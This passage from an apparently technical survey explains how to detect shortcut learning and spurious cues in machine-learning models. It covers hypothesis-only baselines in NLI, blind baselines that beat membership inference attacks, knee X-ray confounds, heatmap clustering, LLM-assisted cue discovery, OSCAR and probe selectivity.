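Researchers can also use a partial-input baseline, which measures how well a model does without the intended evidence. The method has been used longest in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" may follow from one premise and contradict another, so *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences.

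In SNLI, a standard dataset for judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise, a model can often predict the label without seeing the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. This was possible because the paid workers who read each premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label fell into habits. When the hypothesis had to follow from the premise, they tended to drop details of gender and number, so that a woman and two men became "at least three people". When it had to be something that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose. One of their contradictions contained the word "not".

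Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, repeated the comparison with a stronger network, which scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. So a model could achieve most of the full score without the premise.

This doesn't mean that the full model does so. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests that question with altered inputs. As *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out, a score like the 70.10% hints at spurious correlations without revealing what they are.

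Step 3 needs an upper bound on the accuracy achievable from the intended evidence, and this test can't supply that either. A partial-input baseline gives only a lower bound on the accuracy achievable from cues. Even if a model could reach 99% from the hypotheses alone, careful reading of both sentences might reach 99% too. The baseline does demonstrate that a hidden cue works as a rival explanation, which was only a guess before.

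### Blind baselines

A baseline that relies only on a hidden cue sometimes outperforms the method under test. Membership inference, for example, tries to determine whether a given text was part of a language model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted material or for test questions that the model was trained on. Membership inference methods, called attacks, query the trained model and look for evidence in its behaviour that the text was in the training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) outperformed such attacks with "blind" baselines that read the text but never query the model.

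They beat the best reported attack on all eight published test sets they tried. The table shows the five for which they compare the share of training texts detected at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others. Guessing would detect a share equal to the false-alarm rate.

| Test set | Best attack | Blind baseline | What the blind baseline used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | 43.2% | 94.7% | Vocabulary |
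| Preprints, all earlier months against March 2023 | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of the works cited |
| Preprints, February against March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 2.5% | 8.9% | Unusual characters in the captions |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | 18.8% | 55.1% | Formatting of the opening lines |

On the remaining three, which they scored by AUC, the margins were narrower. The widest was 0.914 against 0.880, on extracts from books.

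The trouble came from how researchers assembled the test sets. They usually can't get texts that a company held out from training, so they collect likely training texts from before some date and other texts from after it. In WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the others are about events from 2023 on. A rule that labelled a text "training data" if the latest date in it fell before 2023 detected 52.3% of the training texts and beat every published attack.

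Researchers who tried to prevent this did only partly better. One group compared preprints from two consecutive months, but papers from the second month were still about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a phrase from the template of a conference with a deadline that month. For LAION-MI, researchers translated foreign captions into English, matched them statistically to the training captions, and confirmed the match with a plot. But the translation software never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so a caption that contained one had to be training data. Both groups of old books had been published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its introductory text between adding the two groups, and links ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Without the formatting, the blind baseline still detected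 16.6% of the training books from the text itself.

None of the creators had recorded these cues. The results don't show that the published attacks used them, and Das and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule it out. That is enough to mean the attacks' scores can't be used as evidence that models reveal their training data. There is some evidence that attacks do use such cues. Das and colleagues report that another group found that attacks became more accurate as the time gap between the two sets of texts grew.

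Their remedy is to use models whose developers split one pool of texts at random, trained on one part and published the other. A random split doesn't depend on the texts, so no cue in them, including one nobody has thought of, can reliably separate the two parts. A blind baseline should then do no better than guessing, and any accuracy an attack achieves beyond that must come from the model. If the developers filtered the training part, researchers must apply the same filter to the other part. This is about as good as a test of step 3 can get, but few tasks allow it because it requires assigning labels at random, which is impossible for a label such as skin cancer.

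### When the baseline fails

It is tempting to read a low score from a partial-input baseline as a clean bill of health. Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show why that is a mistake. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, in these combinations:

| Label | Code words (premise + hypothesis) |
|---|---|
| Follows | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradicts | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neither | A+D, C+F, E+B |

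Every code word appears once with each label, so a single code word doesn't predict the label. A baseline that reads the code words in only the premises, or only the hypotheses, can do no better than chance. A model that reads both sentences can look up the pair of code words and get every label right without understanding any English. The invented hospitals that put their markers on opposite sides are an example of the same problem.

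Real datasets contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. That means it solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and adding the noun "camera" led the model to correctly answer "contradicts". In the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling, and workers asked for a contradiction wrote that the child was crying.

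Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. It is arguably weak but real evidence, since people do smile for photographs. Either way, the hypothesis-only baseline had not revealed it.

A baseline can also fail because its model is too weak. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger language model released soon afterwards, easily solved the dataset from the full input. A failed partial-input baseline therefore shows only that the model tested didn't find a cue in the part of the input it was given.

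### Beans, beer and knees

Another way to establish step 3 is to choose a label for which it is almost certainly true. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ordinary image networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. The images, over 25,000 according to Medical Economics (2024), came from a US arthritis study. There is no known way for a knee to show whether a patient eats beans, but the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

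Hill and colleagues link the results to several confounding variables in the images. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, an account from the hospital system where they work, names two kinds, differences in X-ray equipment and the markers that clinics put on their images. If diet varies by region and each region has its own clinic, a network that recognises the clinic can predict diet better than chance. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

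Dartmouth Health describes attempts to correct for these things as only marginally successful, because a network that could no longer use one pattern would learn another that it had previously ignored. Hill and colleagues conclude that preprocessing the images cannot simply remove the features involved.

The scores are far from perfect. If the networks' outputs follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.63 corresponds to about 59% accuracy on a balanced test, and 0.73 to about 67%. The study therefore doesn't show that shortcuts alone can give a model 99% accuracy on an impossible task. It is more useful for judging other results. If the same images and the same kind of network can predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.73, then the same AUC for a newly proposed sign of disease is no reason for excitement. Shortcuts might predict the disease even better than that, because the disease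 might be more closely tied to the clinic than beer drinking is.

Accurate prediction of an implausible label also doesn't rule out the use of real anatomy. Men and women may differ both in their knees and in how often they avoid beer, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from anatomy. That would still be a shortcut, but removing scanner and marker cues would not eliminate it.

### Shuffled labels

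Researchers can also reassign the labels at random, retrain the model and test it again. Shuffling breaks every link between inputs and labels, so accuracy on held-out examples should fall to chance. Accuracy on the training examples may stay high, because a large network can memorise them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that such networks can find chance associations even in random numbers.

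If a model trained on shuffled labels scores clearly above chance on held-out data, something is wrong with the experiment. This check is most useful when each person has several photographs and the shuffle gives all of a person's photographs the same random label. If the model still beats chance, it is probably recognising people who appear in both the training and test sets. Many of the early iris studies had this problem.

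Shuffling the labels can't distinguish a shortcut from a real signal, because it breaks the link between the labels and both. In the iris data, neither mascara nor any feature of the iris itself would still correlate with the label "woman", so a model that relied completely on mascara would pass the test.

A narrower shuffle is more informative. Researchers can swap labels only between examples that share all their known attributes, which preserves whatever the attributes reveal about the label and destroys everything else. The retrained model's score then shows how well it can predict labels by inferring those attributes from the image. If the original model scored 99% and the retrained one scores 65%, the difference comes from something beyond the attributes. This supports step 2 but gives no evidence for or against step 3.

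### Very small training sets

Some shortcuts are easy to learn. A model needs far fewer examples to learn to detect a bright marker in the corner of an image than to recognize the varied appearance of a disease. If a model reaches 99% after training on a few dozen examples of a task that takes doctors years to master, it is reasonable to suspect that it relies on a simple cue.

Retinal sex prediction, by contrast, seems to need many photographs, which counts against a single glaring cue. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, used about 2,500 photographs in all and reached an AUC of at most 0.72 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.77). Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with nearly a thousand times as many. The two groups also used different networks and patients, so the difference in scores may not be due to the number of photographs alone.

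However, learning speed alone doesn't show whether a model uses a shortcut. A faint cue spread over the whole picture may take as many examples to learn as a real signal does, and some tasks are easy enough to learn quickly without a shortcut.

Small datasets also make scores unstable. In one of Berk's experiments, five networks each had an AUC of 0.81 on the images used to decide when to stop training, but between 0.61 and 0.69 on new images. Anyone who runs this check should therefore repeat it with several random training samples and score each model on a large test set that played no part in training.

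### Data from somewhere else

Another check is to test the model on independently collected data, which may lack a cue that came from one clinic's habits. *Auditing Failure Attribution* mentions a version for language tasks, with test examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. If the model has learned the training writers' habits, its accuracy should fall.

A fall in accuracy can have causes other than the loss of a shortcut. Korot's retinal model was 86.5% accurate on UK Biobank and 78.6% accurate on the Moorfields patients, whose photographs came from a different camera. Of the 252 Moorfields photographs, 108 showed disease at the fovea. On the other 144, the model was 85.4% accurate, almost as accurate as on UK Biobank. Most of the drop therefore occurred on the diseased eyes, and the change of camera seems to have mattered little.

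If accuracy holds up on images from other hospitals, the clinic's habits were probably not the source. Berk and colleagues report that networks trained on photographs from Vancouver also worked on a public collection from other hospitals. This makes a cue found only in the Vancouver photographs less likely, but both collections could still share a cue, just as different collections of X-rays contain chest drains.

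Training a new model on the new data, as in the German study, shows only that the second collection also contains something that predicts the label. The two models might rely on different features, and each might have its own shortcut.

### When the cue and the signal always agree

Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 skin lesions, and a lamp in the room used for malignant cases tints one corner of every photograph taken there very slightly blue. No photograph of a benign lesion has this tint. The lesions themselves also contain enough evidence to classify every one correctly. Model A uses only the lesion, and model B uses only the corner.

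Both models classify all 10,000 photographs correctly. Since they give the same answer for every photograph, any score computed from those answers is the same for both, including the AUC, the residual accuracy, the accuracy within any group of patients and the accuracy on any matched test set. More photographs from the same rooms would not help tell them apart. A partial-input baseline given only the corners would score 100%, which would prove that the cue is present in the photographs but would not distinguish A from B.

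Step 3 is false in this clinic because a model can reach perfect accuracy from the lesions alone. The four-step argument therefore gives no reason to suspect either model, even though model B relies entirely on a shortcut. Proving that the intended evidence is sufficient would show only that a model could have used it.

To tell the models apart by their answers, someone has to test them on photographs where the tint in the corner no longer predicts the type of lesion. They could edit the existing photographs, removing the tint from some and adding it to others without touching the lesions, which would change model B's answers but not model A's. They could also photograph new patients under a different lamp. Editing requires someone to suspect the tint first, but new photographs can reveal model B's reliance on it even if nobody suspects it, provided that the new clinic doesn't also use a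 blue lamp.

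## Finding candidate cues that nobody has named

Sometimes people can find a candidate cue just by looking, as Kuehlkamp and colleagues did with mascara. That worked because makeup is visible and they recognised it. Newer methods search more systematically. They take a trained model and its data and return candidates for a person to judge, such as a group of similar images or a short description.

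### Why errors are little help

The model's mistakes are the obvious place to look. If a model treats a sticker beside a skin lesion as a sign of cancer, it will classify benign lesions with stickers as malignant, and anyone who looks through those errors will notice the stickers.

*Domino* (2022) automates this search. It starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. It then groups examples that are alike in embedding, label and the model's prediction. This found rare problem groups better than earlier methods did. When the problem was a strong correlation, a baseline that only sorted examples by their correct and predicted labels sometimes did better than Domino.

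At 99% accuracy, such methods have almost no mistakes to analyse. In 10,000 photographs, the model makes 100 mistakes. If doctors mislabelled a random 0.5% of the photographs, about 50 of those mistakes may be the doctors' and not the model's. If stickers appeared beside 2,000 malignant lesions and 10 benign ones, a model that relied on the stickers would make at most 10 of its 100 mistakes because of them. The model that relies on the blue lamp's tint makes no mistakes, so *Domino* could only group its photographs by class and appearance.

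Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar problem with a training method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples. They left the method out of one experiment because their model's error rate of about 3% was too low for it to work.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) also relies on the model's errors. For each class, the method collects held-out examples that the model assigns to that class, some correctly and some wrongly. If the model labels both a waterbird and a land bird as waterbirds, whatever leads it to the same answer may be a shortcut, such as water in the background. The method searches the model's embeddings for a small set of directions that is enough for the final layer to reproduce its answer for both birds. It uses these directions mainly to retrain the model to ignore them. It doesn't name the cue, so anyone who wants to identify it must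 compare the examples by eye.

This method can go wrong when examples are mislabelled. If a doctor recorded a melanoma as benign and the model classifies it as malignant, the method counts an error. But the photograph shows cancer, as the correctly classified melanomas do, so the method may learn the real signs of the disease as a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues select held-out examples on which the model is confident, and with a near-perfect model, many of the confident "errors" could be correct predictions on mislabelled examples.

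### Clustering heatmaps

Examining how a model reached its correct answers can also reveal a shortcut. A common tool for this is the heatmap (or attribution map), which scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. A single heatmap with high scores in one corner is weak evidence of a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that someone who doesn't know the cue would have to inspect many heatmaps before concluding that the model has no invalid strategy.

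In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed sorting the heatmaps automatically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around him.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), needs a trained model and a set of images, but the model doesn't have to misclassify any of them.

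The method first computes a heatmap for every image by working backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the pixels. It then links the heatmaps in a graph, with stronger links between more similar ones, and looks for clusters with only weak links between them. The user estimates the number of clusters from the graph's eigenvalues, a series of numbers computed from its links. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger. Real groups overlap a little, so the user looks for a large jump between consecutive eigenvalues, called the eigengap.

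SpRAy clusters heatmaps rather than images, so photographs of very different lesions end up together if the model relied on the same corner in all of them. A person then examines each cluster to work out what the model was using. This takes far less time than going through thousands of heatmaps, but the person still has to recognise the cue.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets. It uses the eigengap to rank classes for inspection and plots the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map so that users can see clusters. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the method to brain scans. It clusters both the scans and the heatmaps and computes an average heatmap for each group. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes programs that run the whole procedure.

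SpRAy is best at finding a strategy that a model uses for only some images. If the model relied on the blue corner in every photograph, all the heatmaps would look alike and no cluster would stand out, but the average heatmap would reveal the corner. Neither method would help much with a cue such as overall brightness, which has no particular place in the image.

### Explanations when nobody knows the cue

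Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour reveal a cue to someone who doesn't know about it. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

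To test whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had put in another class, then counted how many switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched. In the normal models they used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for any of the three cues.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps, produced by four different methods.
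- TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined.
- Influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction.

They scored the heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from models that used the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so someone who already suspected the tag could have found support in them. But heatmaps from the normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, one of the four methods scored 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. A heatmap can therefore highlight a conspicuous object that has no effect on the prediction.

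The blurred background was harder to detect. All four heatmap methods performed poorly on it, and so did TCAV, even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for blur explicitly. When they gave TCAV only ordinary clinical concepts, its results did not differ significantly between the models that relied on a cue and the normal ones.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

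| Explanation shown | Model uses a cue, no warning | Model uses a cue, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty models one point lower than people who saw none, but did not clearly reject the models. Only the group given both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected them. TCAV requires the user to define the concept, so it works only if somebody has already thought of the cue.

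The study tested other heatmap methods and did not cluster the maps, so its results don't directly refute SpRAy. But clustering can't correct a heatmap that highlights a tag the model doesn't use. It might group the tagged images neatly and make the mistake more convincing.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On simple computer-drawn shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time from heatmaps when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. When the explanations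 were influential training examples, it was right between 80% and 89% of the time.

That answers the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't provide a way to search. The classifier learned from models that Cardozo and colleagues had built around the cue it was supposed to detect, and nobody can prepare such a training set for an unknown cue.

### Describing image patches in words

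*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for users who don't know what to look for. It produces a short verbal description of each candidate cue. The method works on vision transformers, image models that cut a picture into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each.

One method runs the trained model on held-out images and averages the model's patch vectors within each image. It compresses each average to 50 numbers and splits the images into two clusters. It then takes the 20 most typical images from each cluster and scores their patches by average distance from the other cluster's patches. The 200 highest-scoring patches are those most peculiar to the cluster. A model that can answer questions about images describes each of these patches in a few words, and a language model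 condenses each cluster's descriptions into one sentence about a possible shortcut. A person reads the sentences, looks at the patches, and decides which cluster contains a shortcut.

None of this needs errors, but Kuhn and colleagues also offer an automatic way to choose the cluster, which does use them. It picks the one with the highest value of

*h* + e^(−*b*₁) + (1 − e^(−*b*₂)).

Here *h* measures the extent to which the images in the cluster share one label, with a maximum of 1. Both *b*₁ and *b*₂ are Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The first covers images with the cluster's more common label, and the second covers the rest. A cue should make the model confidently right about the common label and confidently wrong about the other, which gives a low *b*₁ and a high *b*₂.

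A near-perfect model makes hardly any confident mistakes, so *b*₂ and the last term are both close to zero. The middle term is close to 1 for both clusters. That leaves *h*, which is the same for both clusters if they match the two classes. In that case the formula doesn't distinguish between them, and a person has to choose.

Kuhn and colleagues tried the method on three datasets with known cues. In the first, coloured patches appeared in 1,000 of 2,000 images of benign skin lesions and in 10 of 2,000 images of malignant ones. In the second, they added a letter marker to half of the X-rays of healthy knees and to 2.5% of the X-rays of arthritic knees. The third contained photographs of cartons with Chinese watermarks and of similar storage boxes without them. The language models' sentences mentioned blue and yellow circles for the first dataset, letters and numbers for the second, and Chinese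 writing for the third.

Kuhn and colleagues also found evidence that the models used these cues. When they removed patches resembling the suspicious ones from the test images, without retraining the models, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 80.0% on arthritic knees with a marker, from 51.7% to 61.0% on malignant lesions with coloured patches, and from 69.0% to 75.0% on storage boxes with a watermark. The procedure, including retraining, took about two minutes or less on a laptop.

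In a user study, 50 people read three suggested sentences per dataset, without seeing any images, and picked the one most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time, against 51.3% for guessing. The sentences all came from the cluster that the formula had selected, and Kuhn and colleagues had checked that each set included a correct answer. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a good description, but it didn't test whether they could tell when there was no shortcut to find.

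That matters because the method asks the language model to name possible shortcuts for every cluster. For the other knee cluster, one language model suggested that a repeated pattern of bones or shadowy shapes might be a shortcut, and for the other skin cluster it suggested skin texture. A radiologist would dismiss the bones, but a less obvious false suggestion could take longer to rule out.

The three baseline models averaged only 76% to 91% accuracy across the test groups. The supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* describes a harder case, a dataset of celebrity faces on which the model exceeded 90% even in its worst group. The method returned many candidate cues at once, such as neckties, shirt collars and long hair. Many of them correlated with the labels, and when Kuhn and colleagues suppressed one cue, the model relied on another.

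### Laughter, speech and a ticking clock

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use a similar approach for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, and included a case in which the cue was present but the model didn't use it. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind, they built one dataset in which an unrelated sound accompanied every target clip (such as laughter with applause) and one in which it never did.

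One method finds which moments of an audio clip matter by silencing or adding noise to different parts and recording how the classifier's output changes. Six audio-language models then describe the most important tenth of the clip. A language model looks for themes that recur across the descriptions of 30 clips, and a theme is kept if at least three of the six models support it. The method needs access only to the classifier's outputs, and it doesn't need the classifier to make errors.

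The table shows results for classifiers trained with the accompanying sound. Each score is the average of two accuracies, one on the target clips and one on all the others, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Matching theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
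| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

In the first four rows, the classifier did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so it had learned the shortcut. The method clearly named three of the four sounds. It described the wind only as "continuous sound", but someone could still identify the wind by listening to the clips.

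The dog classifier served as a negative control. A clock accompanied every dog in its training data, yet its score barely changed when the clock was absent. The method returned no theme about clocks, so it raised no false alarm here, unlike the heatmaps in Adebayo's study. But this is only one control, and the method produced some odd themes elsewhere. For applause in the dataset without laughter, it suggested "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think that the audio-language models mistook dense clapping for an explosion and music that cut off abruptly for a beep. Crowd noise also came up, and 21 of the 30 applause clips did have labels for crowd sounds. Someone has to listen to the clips to tell real candidate cues from transcription errors.

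### Patterns that a computer can check

In text, a language model can propose a suspect in a form that a computer can check on every example. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava start with 5,000 training examples, drawn evenly from the classes, and proceed as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
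2. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the first one repairs it if necessary. The program merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that accompany a label more often than chance would explain, correcting for the number of patterns tested. The pattern must pass again on examples held back from the first test.
4. The program checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
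5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and the program measures how much the classifier's output changes.

Proposing cues in steps 1 to 3 doesn't require errors, or even a trained classifier. Step 4 requires both, because it looks for wrong answers on counterexamples. A near-perfect model will make few such errors, and a cue that never accompanies the wrong label has no counterexamples. In that case, a researcher would have to skip step 4 and go straight to the edits.

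The optional filter in step 3 could also discard a shortcut. It drops patterns that occur in nearly every example of a class, because they may be part of the definition of the class. A similar filter would drop a blue tint that appeared in every malignant photograph. Such a cue is most likely when a model is near-perfect, so a researcher should check what the filter removes.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the procedure on MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The procedure found ten patterns, including the already known links between overlapping wording and "follows" and between negation and "contradicts". Edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative, used six.

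Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present as when it was absent (an odds ratio of 10), so it would have ranked high on a list of candidate cues sorted only by correlation with the label.

On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the procedure again produced ten patterns. Six contained words for groups of people and covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, although the language model had not seen those annotations. The procedure missed the words for men and women. A simpler search for the ten single words most closely tied to the labels returned only insults. The edits suggested that both models used all ten patterns, but Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns from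 a comment at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit. When they removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on film reviews labelled as positive or negative. It found patterns with odds ratios averaging about 5, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 that occurred often enough to test. The researchers had expected this, because words such as "wonderful" express what the task measures. Another possible reason is that the edits preserve a review's overall sentiment, so the remaining words may have been enough for the classifier to give the same answer. A shortcut carried by many words at once could produce the same result.

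The search covers only patterns that someone could write as a short rule, so it would miss shortcuts based on topic or style, which usually don't fit that form. On one part of a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, it tested 95 candidates and didn't confirm a correlation for any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the data might contain no surface cue, or might contain one that their rules can't express.

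The procedure needs almost no human labour until the end, when a person has to decide whether a confirmed pattern is a shortcut or part of the task. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 had preserved the correct label, which suggests that the language models do most of the earlier work reliably.

### Locating a cue that people cannot see

A description doesn't help when people can't perceive the cue. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but doctors generally can't name features that would let them do so reliably. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present OSCAR, a method that locates such cues by comparing models, so nobody has to recognise them in a heatmap.

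OSCAR requires a recorded attribute, so it can't discover a cue unrelated to anything the dataset records. It can help when the dataset records the patient's sex or the clinic, but nobody knows what in the image reveals it.

One way to test whether a model uses an attribute as a shortcut is to compare it with two other models. The first performs the same task but was trained on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated. The second predicts the attribute itself. If the suspect model uses the shortcut, it should focus on some of the same regions as the attribute model, beyond those the task requires.

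For each model, OSCAR computes a heatmap for every test image and divides it into regions. It ranks the regions in each image from most to least important, then takes each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one list of ranks per model. OSCAR uses the balanced model's list to predict the suspect model's list and the attribute model's list, and subtracts each prediction from the actual list. The correlation between the two remainders measures shortcut use, and a map shows how much each region contributes to it. None of these steps uses the suspect model's errors.

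Achara and colleagues trained suspect models on data in which sex almost determined the label. In one set of chest X-rays, 9,950 of 10,000 training images followed the pattern. The correlation between sex and label was 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for blond hair in photographs of faces, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

A high correlation alone would be hard to interpret. Achara and colleagues tested its significance by shuffling the regions, but neighbouring parts of a heatmap tend to have similar scores, so this test probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. They found more convincing evidence by gradually adding training images that broke the pattern. The models did better on the groups they had previously got wrong, and the correlation fell. A probe could still predict the patient's sex from the models' internals about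 as well as before, so the correlation was measuring something other than whether the models encoded sex.

OSCAR needs a balanced training set, which can be hard to assemble. The face collection had only 1,374 suitable photographs of blond men, but the design called for 2,500. If an attribute always accompanied the label, nobody could train the balanced model on the existing data. OSCAR also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a given region shows roughly the same thing in each.

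As the training data became more balanced, the correlation went from strongly positive to negative for the faces, but only moved towards zero for the chest X-rays. Achara and colleagues take the result for faces as a sign that the cues to gender are in particular parts of the face, which the retrained models came to avoid. They suggest that the cue to sex in the X-rays is more diffuse, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image, though they caution that the models may not use the features that people would expect. A map of such a diffuse cue has no small region to inspect or edit.

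## What probing a model's internals can show

A neural network turns an input into an answer in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. Researchers can train a probe to predict an attribute from any of these lists. If the probe predicts the attribute well, and its accuracy isn't due to the probe's own learning, the network encodes the attribute at that layer.

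### Training a probe

Suppose a network classifies skin lesions, and someone wants to know whether it encodes which clinic took each photograph. They run the trained network on photographs from known clinics, save the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the clinic from them, leaving the network unchanged. They then test the probe on photographs of other patients.

The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A small neural network can also serve as a probe and pick up combinations of activations that a linear probe misses, but its success is harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that activations may preserve nearly everything about the input, in which case a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn any task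 from them. A high score would then reflect what the probe learned rather than how the network represents its input.

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to check how much a probe could memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary pairings, so a probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

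| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, explains that low selectivity leaves open where the accuracy came from. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the property is absent.

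Not everyone accepts this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one category in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random categories. Selectivity ranked it the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The random categories are assigned by word, and activations encode which word is present, so a probe's success on the control partly reflects information already in the activations.

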